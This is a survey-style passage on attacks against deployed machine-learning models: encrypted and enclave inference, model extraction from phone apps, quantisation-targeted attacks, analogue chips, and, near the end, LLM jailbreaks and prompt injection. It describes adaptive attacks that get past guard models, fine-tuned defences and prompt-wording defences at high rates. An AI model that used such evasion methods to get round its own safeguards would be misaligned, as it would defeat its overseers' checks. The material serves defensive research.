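Measurements of how polynomial activations affect ordinary adversarial attacks are scarce and don't agree well. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data*, found that an existing query attack, SimBA-DCT, succeeded about 80% less often on a network converted for encryption than on the original. Adding noise to the input also protected the converted network about 32% less well. They attribute this to the square function that replaced the ReLU, since squaring shrinks small numbers (0.1 becomes 0.01) and the noise fades as it passes through the network. The conversion also rounded the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the polynomials.

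The apparent gain in robustness from polynomials is doubtful, and a defender shouldn't count on it for protection. In *RobPI*, the same SimBA-DCT attack made a converted CIFAR-10 network give the attacker's chosen answer for 74% of images, and an attack designed for such networks did so for 94%.

Polynomial replacements for ReLU also create a new way for a model to fail. The polynomial given earlier is close to ReLU between −1 and 1, but at x = 10 it gives about 52 instead of 10. Applying the same polynomial to 52 gives about 1,300. In *Sisyphus*, Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) tried several ways of replacing every ReLU in a deep network with a low-degree polynomial, and the values eventually grew exponentially in all of them.

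Designers usually choose a polynomial's range by running sample images through the network and recording the values that occur. Kern and colleagues searched for altered images that produce values outside that range. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) on the unencrypted network to push its internal values away from the middle of their expected ranges, allowing rotations of up to 17° and changes of up to 15/255 per pixel value. The search succeeded for 46.7% of the images on the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, but for only 0.1% on the smaller one.

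Kern and colleagues ran a sample of overflowing digit images under real encryption, and every one produced a corrupted result. The server can't notice this, because the damage appears only when the client decrypts. They treat overflow as a possible accident, and honest users can cause it. A network whose ranges came from one collection of handwritten digits overflowed on 5.2% of the digits in another. An attacker could also deliberately search for inputs that overflow. These wouldn't let the attacker choose the answer, but they could stop a camera from recognising an intruder.

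Kern and colleagues prove limits on every internal value for all permitted inputs, then fit the polynomials to those limits, which makes overflow impossible for those inputs. Accuracy on the larger network fell only from 77.3% to 75.1%. The proof doesn't rule out ordinary adversarial examples, which keep every value in range but are still misclassified.

Another way to speed up private inference is to remove most of the ReLUs without replacing them. *Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference* (Sarkar, Kundu and Beerel, 2024) cuts a ResNet-18 from 557,000 ReLUs to 50,000. With adversarial training, the full network reached 51.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack, and the reduced one 45.0%. Comparable networks without adversarial training stayed below 1%, whether or not their ReLUs had been reduced. Adversarial training therefore keeps most of its benefit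 after the reduction, and the supplier can do this training before any encryption is applied.

Their networks also kept clean accuracies of 95.9% and 93.7%. These seem too high for adversarial training because each network has one mode for clean pictures and another for attacked ones, and each accuracy was measured in the matching mode. A real service would have to guess which mode to use, and an attacker could try to make it guess wrong.

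### Clients who cheat in two-party inference

In two-party inference, the client and the server work through the network together, one layer at a time. They split every internal value into two random-looking shares that add up to it. If the first layer gives −4, the client might hold 6 and the server −10, and neither can tell the true value from their own share. A cryptographic procedure then converts both shares into new shares of the ReLU's output. This avoids polynomials but requires a lot of communication. Sarkar and colleagues cite an estimate that ReLU layers have about 340 times the overhead of convolutions.

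Many of these protocols assume that the client follows the rules. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a client who breaks them can recover the model's weights. In the example, the ReLU should turn −4 into 0, which hides the layer's output from anyone trying to reconstruct the weights. The cheating client adds 100 to their share of the value, so the shares add up to 96. Because 96 is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The client then subtracts 100 from their new share, which brings the value back to −4. As Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues explain in their slides on the work, this removes the ReLU from the network. Without its ReLUs, the network is a chain of additions and multiplications, so the client can find the weights by solving linear equations.

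The attack needed between 22 and 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box extraction, and it worked on networks 100 times deeper. It recovers the weights exactly, so the client can run white-box attacks such as PGD locally. Fully homomorphic inference doesn't have this weakness, because the client never handles the values between layers.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues responded with Muse, a protocol that attaches a tag to each of the client's shares. The client can't compute a valid tag for an altered share, so the server can detect the change. For the ReLU step, the client gets the data needed to continue only if the share is valid. The live part of the protocol takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as an equivalent that trusts the client. The preparation beforehand adds more overhead, with a twentyfold increase in communication according to the slides. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) designed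 a successor, *SIMC*, to be as efficient as protocols that trust the client.

Muse returns the client to black-box access and no further, so the usual query attacks still work.

Some suppliers of homomorphic inference run it on servers rented from another company. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) describe an undetectable way to steal the model in this arrangement. A supplier who encrypts customers' data but gives the model to a third party should list that party among the possible attackers.

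### Enclaves that hide all or part of a model

A processor with an enclave encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other programs from reading it. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave. A supplier can check the attestation before sending a model's weights to a customer's machine.

If the enclave holds the whole model and works as intended, an attacker who owns the machine has only black-box access to the model but can make unlimited queries. Unlike a server using homomorphic encryption, the program in the enclave works on the decrypted image, so it can clean inputs, compare queries and withhold scores at ordinary speed. Its query log must be stored securely, or the owner may be able to erase it by restarting the machine.

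Putting a whole model in an enclave can be slow, so some designs hide only part of it. *Pelta* (2023) is meant for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each holds a copy. It hides the first steps of a vision transformer, a common type of image network. Let h be the output of the hidden steps and J the table of how h responds to each pixel. The gradient that PGD needs is

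∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇ₕL

An attacker who controls the device can compute the last factor from the exposed layers but doesn't know J, so they can't carry the calculation all the way back to the pixels. A longer paper on the same defence, *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), reports that the defence made strong gradient attacks less effective, including one designed for transformers.

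Pelta's developers call it gradient masking, which doesn't stop Square Attack because that attack doesn't use gradients. The device's owner can run Square Attack with unlimited queries. An attacker could also use a version of BPDA, estimating the hidden Jacobian from the first layers of a similar public network. Pelta needs tests against both attacks before anyone relies on it.

Partial hiding also does a poor job of keeping the model secret. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) found that attackers could still steal private information from existing designs that split a model between an enclave and ordinary memory. The best split varied between models and datasets, so no single split solved the problem. An attacker who has the public network the supplier started from can use it to help fill in the hidden layers.

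The researchers' alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before training. The supplier leaves a public network outside the enclave and puts everything private into small added slices, which stay inside. This protected the private parts about as well as hiding the whole model, with about a tenth of the computation. A later version, *TEESlice* (2024), extends the method to large language models.

A design that resists theft can still help someone who wants to fool the model. TEESlice leaves the public backbone visible, and Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack needs nothing else. That attack might transfer less well to a model with added slices. A supplier should test whether it does, because the figures on theft don't measure this.

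### Reading an enclave's memory with a $1,000 device

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on enclaves in current server processors. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device can be built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $1,000, and the attack extracts secrets from both Intel and AMD enclaves.

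The attack works without breaking the cipher. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the attacker watches data with few possible values and builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the originals. This is possible when the same value, stored in the same place, always encrypts to the same result. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices on the previous generation of memory.

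The attacker can also steal the keys that sign attestations. A machine with a stolen key could pose as a genuine enclave, and a supplier who trusted it would send the model's weights to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the attack requires physical access to the machine, so a customer who only rents time on a guarded server can't carry it out. But the company that runs the server could, and so could a customer who keeps a sealed model on their own premises.

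Intel considers physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to issue a fix. A supplier whose model runs on a server that the attacker can open should therefore test the model against a white-box attacker. Phones use different enclaves, so TEE.fail is not evidence about those.

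### Scrambling images with a secret key

A different kind of defence, also called encryption, scrambles each image with a secret key before passing it to a model trained on images scrambled with the same key. It is meant to stop attacks rather than protect privacy, and the server can still read everything. An outside defender can't add it to an existing model, because an ordinary model doesn't recognise scrambled images.

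*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) tests three ways to scramble an image. Each divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, with 48 colour values per block, and applies the same change to every block. The first shuffles the values in a block, the second inverts half of them, so that a brightness of 200 becomes 55, and the third replaces half of them using a secret lookup table. Working in small blocks preserves the image's overall layout. Taran and colleagues' earlier scheme shuffled the whole image, and its accuracy on unattacked images in this comparison was only 65% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

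With the lookup table, the model classified 92.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary model. Under a PGD attack that used the wrong key, it classified 91.5% correctly, far above what adversarial training achieves. The important question is therefore how much the attacker can find out. The accompanying table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| What the attacker has | Shuffling | Flipping | Lookup table |
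|---|---|---|---|
| The weights and a key found by random guessing | 4.5% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| A similar model trained with a different key | 5.1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| The weights and a key improved step by step | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3.3% |

In the last row, the attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the model's accuracy rises. This works for flipping because even a partly correct key improves accuracy, so the attacker can tell when they are getting closer.

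AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never has the correct key, so the table has no row for it. With shuffling or flipping, an attacker who had the weights and the key could run PGD on the scrambled image and then unscramble the result. Neither operation changes the size of an alteration, so a change of 8 brightness steps is still 8 steps after unscrambling. The model wasn't trained to resist this attack, so it should nearly always succeed. With the estimated key for flipping, it succeeded 78% of the time.

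They also assume that the attacker never sees an answer computed with the correct key, which excludes the most obvious attack on an API. If the service scrambles each incoming image itself, every ordinary query returns such an answer, and the attacker can run Square Attack without knowing that a key exists. The low success rates in the table don't cover this case.

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) tested another keyed defence, LINAC, in a similar way. None of 100,000 randomly guessed keys gave a useful substitute for the real one. When the attacker trained surrogate models with the ten most promising keys, robust accuracy stayed above 83% against attacks on any one surrogate. This is good evidence that the key is hard to guess, but that doesn't protect it from being stolen. Replacing a stolen key in AprilPyone and Kiya's scheme means retraining the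 model, so the scheme doesn't meet Carlini and colleagues' requirement that a secret be easy to change.

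## Models on phones, small chips and analogue hardware

Enclaves are rarely practical for models built into phone apps. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) found in *Mind Your Weight(s)* that 54% of apps with such models use the phone's graphics processor, which a program inside an enclave can't easily reach. A model in ordinary memory has much less protection, and anyone who installs the app has a copy to study.

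### Taking a model out of an app

Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 that had built-in models, 41% stored them as plain files that anyone could copy from the app package. The rest encrypted them, but an app has to decrypt its model before running it. The researchers ran apps on their own phone and copied the decrypted models from memory, usually just before the app released that memory. They report that this worked for 66% of the apps with encrypted models. Many apps license the same models from a few suppliers, so 18 recovered models exposed 347 apps.

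On-device models often do the jobs an attacker would most like to interfere with. Many apps used them to recognise faces, read bank cards or check that the camera was seeing a live person instead of a photo. Sun and colleagues found no security-critical uses among the apps that sent their data to a remote model.

Others have since automated the theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, although copying models from memory failed more often on real apps than in the laboratory. It also describes DeMistify, a tool that reused the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Some makers compile the model into program code, but tools such as *NeuroDeX* (2025) can turn that code back into a model.

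Phone operating systems also include models. According to *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Apple devices have hundreds, for tasks such as sorting text messages and analysing photos. An attacker needs Apple's firmware files or a phone with its restrictions removed to extract them, but has to do this only once to study a model that runs on many phones. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the model that Android uses to detect sensitive images and showed how to bypass it.

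### Turning a stolen file into an attack

A stolen model file doesn't immediately give the attacker everything needed for a white-box attack. Phone software usually supports only the forward pass, so it can't compute gradients. The file also may not show how the app prepares images or what each output means.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 245 different models from 62,583 apps for *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*. Standard attack programs worked directly on only 16 of the models. The researchers then built a tool that traces an app's code to determine how it scales images and how it uses the model's output. With this information, they could attack 116 models, or 47%. The low initial figure mostly reflected missing information that an attacker can recover from the app.

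An attacker can also get gradients from the public model that the app's maker started with. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, extracted 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones. They set aside 182 identical ones and compared the other 85 with public models, using the similarity score

S = 2m / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of layers in the two models and m is the length of the longest sequence of matching layers that appears in both in the same order. For example, if an app's maker adds two layers to a public model with 64, the score is 2 × 64 / (66 + 64), or 0.98. The comparison found a public model with a score above 0.8 for 43 of the 85.

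Huang and colleagues attacked ten of these apps with images altered to fool the matching public model. On average, 23% of the images fooled the app, compared with 7% when they used a randomly chosen public model. The success rate was highest, at 57%, for a skin-cancer app whose model was 98% similar to the public one. They used only ten pictures per app, so the individual rates are rough. The averages probably understate the danger, because Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack, which targets a public network's internal features, worked almost as well as white-box attacks.

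Newer tools let the attacker work on the app's own model. The survey *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026) describes two, REOM and TIM, which convert a phone model back into a form that lets the attacker compute gradients. It also reports that *Smart App Attack* (2022), a follow-up to Huang and colleagues' work, succeeded against 38 of 53 apps built on public models.

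### Getting the picture onto someone else's phone

An attacker who has the model still doesn't control which images the victim's phone feeds into it. According to the survey, this is the main practical obstacle to adversarial attacks on phones, because users normally take or choose their own pictures. For example, an attacker may easily compute an adversarial image for a plant-identification app but have almost no way to get it into the victim's app.

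The obstacle disappears when the app judges something that other people supply. A spammer writes the messages that a filter checks, and a burglar can choose what to show a security camera. The phone's owner can attack even more simply, by altering the app to ignore the model's output. A bank that checks customers' faces on their own phones therefore has to worry about changes to the app as well as altered faces.

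### How rounding hides some changes and enlarges others

Developers usually shrink a model before putting it on a phone. The most common method, quantisation, rounds the model's numbers so that each can be stored in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32.

Suppose a layer rounds its outputs to the nearest 0.1, and the next layer adds three of them and doubles the total. If all three are 0.51, they round to 0.5 and the result is 3.0. An attack that raises each of them to 0.53 has no effect, because they still round to 0.5. But if they start at 0.54, an equally large attack raises them to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the result rises from 3.0 to 3.6. Without rounding, it would have risen by only 0.12, so rounding has made the effect five times as large.

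A deep network can also enlarge a change from layer to layer until it crosses rounding boundaries. This may explain a result from *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019). According to the summary in *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022), quantised models resisted small attacks better than the originals but did worse once the attack passed a certain size.

Other evidence is mixed. Deng and colleagues found that attacks on quantised app models succeeded 5 to 10% less often than attacks on unquantised versions. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cites one study in which moderate quantisation improved robustness and another in which robustness rose and fell as the number of bits changed.

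Quantisation can also make a model look robust when it isn't, because rounding inside the network masks the gradient just as rounding the pixels does. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking gradients from a training version of the model, which simulates the rounding but still has usable gradients. With these gradients, PGD fooled three 8-bit ImageNet classifiers on at least 98.4% of images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so the rounding gave these models almost no protection against an attacker with a usable gradient.

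### Fooling the phone's model but not the original

Quantisation typically has little effect on average accuracy, but it changes more answers than the average suggests. In Hao and colleagues' tests, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.1% to 70.1%, yet on 8.1% of the images, one version was right and the other wrong. Quantisation corrected some errors and introduced others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

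Hao and colleagues designed an attack, DIVA, that exploits these differences. It searches for a change that the original model tolerates but the phone's model doesn't, by maximising

L = P_original(y) − c · P_phone(y)

where each P is the probability that a model gives to the correct class y, and c sets how much weight the attack puts on fooling the phone. The attacker maximises L with the same small steps as in PGD.

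For one picture, the original model gave "pineapple" a probability of 100%, and the phone's model gave it 98.5%. With c = 1, L was therefore 0.015. After the attack, the original model still gave "pineapple" 76.1%, but the phone's model gave "cairn" (a pile of stones) 79.2%. That left at most 20.8% for "pineapple", so L rose to at least 0.55.

A company may have thousands of slightly different versions of a model on different phones, but it usually investigates problems using the original. If a customer reports a wrong answer, engineers run the picture through the original, get the correct answer and may conclude that nobody attacked the phone. The table shows how often an attack fooled the quantised model while the original still answered correctly. The ranges cover three network designs.

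| Attack | What the attacker has | Phone wrong, original right |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | The phone's model | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA | Both models | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA | The phone's model | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA | Neither model's weights | 30.3–77.2% |

The third row describes the most likely attacker, who has extracted a model from a phone but can't reach the company's servers. This attacker trains a full-precision copy to imitate the phone's model and uses it in place of the original. In the last row, the attacker has to build copies of both the original and the phone's model.

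DIVA also worked on models shrunk by pruning, which removes the least important weights. In a face-recognition test, the quantised model identified the actor Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original model still recognised Cage.

Adversarial training made the original model and the phone's model more likely to fail together. When the phone ran a quantised version of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD fooled the phone's model but not the original on only 10.5% of images, and DIVA did so on about 21% at its best setting. The phone's model was still vulnerable, with an accuracy of just 22.6% under PGD. The company would be more likely to notice the attack when it checked the original, but the phone would still usually give the wrong answer.

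The company should therefore test the exact version that runs on the phone, and keep a copy of each version to investigate complaints. It could also run a suspicious picture through both models and look for disagreement. For the ResNet-50, this would flag at least 8.1% of innocent pictures, which is too many to investigate. This check is more practical for the face-recognition models, which were 99.4% and 99.0% accurate. Two models can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so these would disagree on at most 1.6% of ordinary faces.

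### Computing with imprecise hardware

Analogue in-memory computing saves energy by doing the arithmetic in the memory that holds the weights, but it is less exact than ordinary digital chips, which give the same answer every time. IBM Research describes a chip that stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, or how easily current flows through it.

The chip feeds in the inputs as voltages. The current through each device is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents on a shared wire add up to the weighted sum that a network layer needs. For example, if the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts and the conductances are 20 and 30 microsiemens, the currents are 2 and 6 microamps, and the wire carries 8 microamps.

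In practice, the second device might end up with a conductance of 28, and the wire would carry 7.6. Some of these errors arise once, when someone programs the weights into the chip, and others change each time the chip uses the weights. An attacker who computes a gradient from the intended weights therefore uses a slightly wrong model. *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight* studied this effect as a possible defence.

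Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2025), in *The inherent adversarial robustness of analog in-memory computing*, tested it on a real chip and published the results in *Nature Communications*. Their IBM chip has 64 cores and room for about 4.2 million weights. They used a small CIFAR-10 classifier and compared five versions of it:

| Version | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 88.4% |
| Network retrained with noise on its weights | 87.8% |
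| Retrained network on a simulated digital chip, with 4-bit weights | 86.6% |
| Retrained network on a simulated analogue chip | 84.9% |
| Retrained network on the real analogue chip | 84.3% |

PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only a few isolated pixels, all succeeded least often against the real analogue chip. Their success rates were higher against the digital chip, higher still against the retrained network, and highest against the original network. Square Attack and OnePixel don't use gradients, so disturbed gradients can't fully explain the analogue chip's resistance.

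Part of the improvement came from the retraining, which prepares a network for the chip's errors. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) likewise found that such training significantly improved robustness, even when the trainer had limited knowledge of the errors.

The comparison was also uneven. Lammie and colleagues attacked each of the other versions directly, but they used the simulated chip to compute the attacks on the real one. They therefore ran a further test in which the attacker had the chip itself.

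### When the attacker has the chip

An attacker with the chip can measure the weights it really uses. Lammie and colleagues sent 2,000 random inputs x through each block of memory, recorded the outputs y and looked for the weights G that best explained them:

Ĝ = argmin over G of Σ ‖Gx − y‖₂

They then ran PGD with the chip in the loop. The chip processed each image, and an ordinary computer used the measured weights to calculate the gradient for the next step. They also ran OnePixel, which needs only the chip's outputs. They tested both attacks on 1,000 images.

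Both attacks worked better than those computed on the simulation. They still succeeded less often than the same attacks on the digital chip, so some protection remained even against an attacker with full access. The paper reports these results as curves across attack strengths and gives no single robust accuracy figure to compare with other defences.

The PGD attack, as the paper describes it, uses one pass through the chip for each step. An attacker who averaged several passes, as EOT does, would probably do better, because averaging would remove much of the noise that changes from one use to the next. Fixed errors are easier to deal with, since an attacker can measure them once and allow for them. In Lammie and colleagues' simulations, fixed and changing errors gave about the same robustness, so a better attack could remove a large part of the benefit.

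In their experiments, attacks computed on the simulation succeeded about as often on the real chip as on the simulation, even though the simulation didn't copy that chip's individual errors. This casts doubt on their suggestion that an attack developed on one chip would be of little use against others because each has its own errors.

The protection may also shrink, because designers are trying to make analogue chips more precise. Lammie and colleagues expect this and suggest adding noise deliberately. For the same loss of accuracy, noise on a layer's outputs protected the network better than noise on its weights. Until someone compares an analogue chip with an adversarially trained network under a stronger attack, a buyer should treat the chip's noise as a small extra protection.

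### What a phone has time to do

A defence on a phone has to be fast as well as strong. Suppose the model takes 30 milliseconds per picture and processes noisy copies one at a time. The table uses the earlier figures for randomized smoothing, with σ = 0.25 and assuming all votes agree.

| Defence on the phone | Time per picture | What an attacker with the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject answers with low scores | 0.03 seconds | Search for a confident wrong answer |
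| Compress or round the picture | Slightly over 0.03 seconds | Include this step in the attack |
| Vote over 10 noisy copies | 0.3 seconds | Average over the noise |
| Vote over 100 copies | 3 seconds | Make a change larger than 0.375 |
| Vote over 1,000 copies | 30 seconds | Make a change larger than 0.62 |
| Vote over 10,000 copies | 5 minutes | Make a change larger than 0.80 |

Ten copies are too few for a useful certificate. Even if they all agree, the lower bound on the winning class's probability is only 0.501, which gives a radius of less than 0.001.

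A three-second delay may be acceptable when a bank checks a customer's face once, but not for live video. At 30 frames a second, the phone has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and running the model once takes nearly all of that. A smaller chip that needs one second per picture would take 100 seconds to vote over 100 copies.

These times leave out the denoiser that an ordinary model needs. If the denoiser takes as long to run as the classifier, the voting times double. The diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used is too slow for these devices, since it is slow even on a data-centre GPU.

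Adversarial training adds nothing to the running time, so an app's maker should consider it for the next update.

### Filtering, cleaning or sending the picture to a server

Rejecting predictions with low scores is the easiest defence, but attackers can produce high scores. A 90% threshold would have rejected DIVA's pineapple prediction, which scored 79.2%, but accepted the false identification of Jerry Seinfeld, which scored 95.7%.

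Light cleaning of the input, such as JPEG compression, stops only attackers who don't know how the app prepares its images, and Deng and colleagues' tool extracts this information. Choosing the crop or the noise at random doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to optimise the attack across many random choices.

Offloading means sending the picture to a model on a server. The server can run a larger model that the attacker doesn't have, keep a log of queries and take a vote without draining the phone's battery. But the app then needs a connection, and the user loses the privacy of keeping pictures on the phone.

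It would be safer for an app to send the server every picture on which a mistake would do serious harm, such as a face scan used to unlock a bank account, and let the phone handle the rest. If the app sent only the pictures that the phone's model was unsure about, the server would never receive the ones that the model got wrong with high confidence.

The server's model should also have different origins from the phone's and, preferably, adversarial training. In Hao and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, a server running the full-precision original would correct almost all of DIVA's successes, because DIVA deliberately leaves the original with the right answer. But an attacker who knew about the server would aim to fool both models, and PGD often did. It fooled the phone's model on 98.7% of images, and the original was right on only 40.8%, so both were wrong on about 58%. Whichever model the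 server runs, the maker should test the combination against attacks that target the two models together.

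## Language models reached only through an API

Many firms build assistants on a language model they can reach only through its provider's API. One such assistant might read incoming email, look up customer records and send replies.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its maker meant to prevent, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that the model will read for an innocent user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreaks usually aim at content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users, for example by sending their private data to a stranger.

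### What carries over from image classifiers

Attackers of language models can have almost the same levels of access as attackers of classifiers. Nasr and colleagues consider white-box attackers, black-box attackers who see a score for each possible next token (a word or word fragment), and others who see only the finished text. This last group is similar to label-only attackers of classifiers.

The limit ε on the size of a change does not carry over to text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting every word can preserve it. A jailbreak also need not be an altered version of a clean prompt, so there may be no distance to measure. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal.

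A program can often tell whether a prompt injection succeeded, for example by checking whether the assistant sent a forbidden email. A jailbreak succeeds only if the reply is actually harmful, and researchers usually leave that judgment to another language model, which attackers can also fool. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Gradient attacks are weaker on text because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. GCG, the best-known one, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a 20-token string. PGD finds adversarial images far better than any person could, but skilled people still often outperform automated attacks on language models. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence that a language model's defence is robust than surviving PGD is for an image classifier.

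### Defences for the firm and defences for the provider

| Defence | What it does | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Tells the model which text to trust | Firm |
| Guard model | Checks requests, documents or replies | Firm or provider |
| Voting over altered prompts | Compares replies to several versions of a request | Firm |
| Checks in ordinary code | Blocks replies that contain known secrets | Firm |
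| Limits on tools and data | Restricts what planted text can trigger | Firm |
| Safety fine-tuning | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions | Provider |
| Probes | Read the model's internal activity for signs of harm | Provider |

Changing the prompt is the easiest defence to apply. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for assistants with tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences. Nasr and colleagues used an attack that adapted to the defence, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

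### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including those two. Their attacks all repeat a cycle of proposing texts, scoring how well they work and using the scores to propose better ones. They searched in four ways: with gradients, with reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write attacks), with a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the changes, and with a competition among more than 500 people. For each defence, they picked the method that seemed most likely to work.

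| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Prompt wording | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt wording found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tuning | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Guard model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Guard model | 71% |
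| Data Sentinel | Test task with a secret key | Above 80% |
| MELON | Second run with a hidden request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Fine-tuning failed because it used attacks collected beforehand, whereas effective adversarial training searches for new attacks at every step. The same problem was already known from work on image models.

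The MELON defense runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted text. Attackers who knew the design succeeded 95% of the time, but those who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the design secret did not protect MELON well.

The rates don't measure the resources an attack needs, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers large computing budgets. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants in all of them. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone in the competition broke it, so a single attacker would do worse. The automated search also saw the guard models' confidence scores, which a firm can hide. Hiding them would not be enough, since people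 still got 123 injections past the guard models under the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues recommend guard models only as one layer of defense, useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Newer defences have helped little. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack using only queries and found leading prompt-injection defences vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

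### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts the vote from randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. The firm makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and sends them all to the model. A judge J gives each reply a 1 if the jailbreak worked and a 0 if it didn't. The firm then computes

V = 1 if (1/N) Σ J(replyⱼ) > γ, and 0 otherwise

where γ is usually one half, and returns one of the replies that agree with V.

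Voting across altered copies of a prompt helps against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, such as GCG's. If an attack works on 30% of altered copies, it has only a 4.7% chance of working on at least six out of ten, which it needs to get past the vote. But an attack in plain language may survive a few typing errors. If it works on 80% of copies, it gets past the vote 97% of the time, so voting makes this attack more reliable.

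*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how SmoothLLM affects both attack success and ordinary answers. On Qwen-7B, an older open model, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 59.1% to 31.9% but barely affected AutoDAN, which refines whole prompts (50.9% to 49.4%). It also made ordinary answers worse. A judge preferred the undefended model's answers to those of a fixed older model 79.8% of the time, compared with 39.8% when SmoothLLM was used. On Gemini 3 Flash, this rate fell less, from 98.4% to 90.3%.

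*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning. In Li and colleagues' tests, this cut GCG's success rate on Qwen-7B to 7.2%, but the preference rate was still only 46.0%. Both versions multiply the firm's API bill by the number of copies. They also lack a useful counterpart to the certified radius for images, because an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

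### A guard model that rewrites requests

EvoDefense, which Li and colleagues propose as an alternative, uses three extra models and needs no access to the main model's weights:

1. A small classifier labels each request safe or unsafe. Safe requests go straight to the main model.
2. For an unsafe request, a guard model with four billion weights writes a replacement prompt, which summarises the task, lists the risky parts and explains how to respond. The main model never sees the original.
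3. Another model scores the reply from 1 (fully harmful) to 10 (harmless). If the score is too low, the guard tries again with the failed attempts in view.

One round of defence on Gemini 3 Flash cut the success rates of three automated jailbreak methods from about 30% to 6–10%, and lowered the preference rate by less than one point. Li and colleagues also let one of these methods, AutoDAN-Turbo, adapt to the defended system. Across four open models, its success rate fell from 30–45% to 6–11%.

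That adaptive test was mild because it allowed only 20 rounds and the guard had trained on attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo. In the comparison with other defences, adding a rival called Self Defend to Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently raised AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 4.1% to 73.8%, which suggests a problem in how that defence was run or scored.

Similar claims have failed before. *DARWIN* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded more than 92% of the time against the released models of two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC. Like EvoDefense, both projects trained an attacker and a defender against each other, but they fine-tuned the main model, so the result doesn't directly apply to EvoDefense. A test of EvoDefense should target the small classifier it uses as a first step, because any request the classifier labels safe reaches the main model unchanged.

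### Can a weaker filter catch everything?

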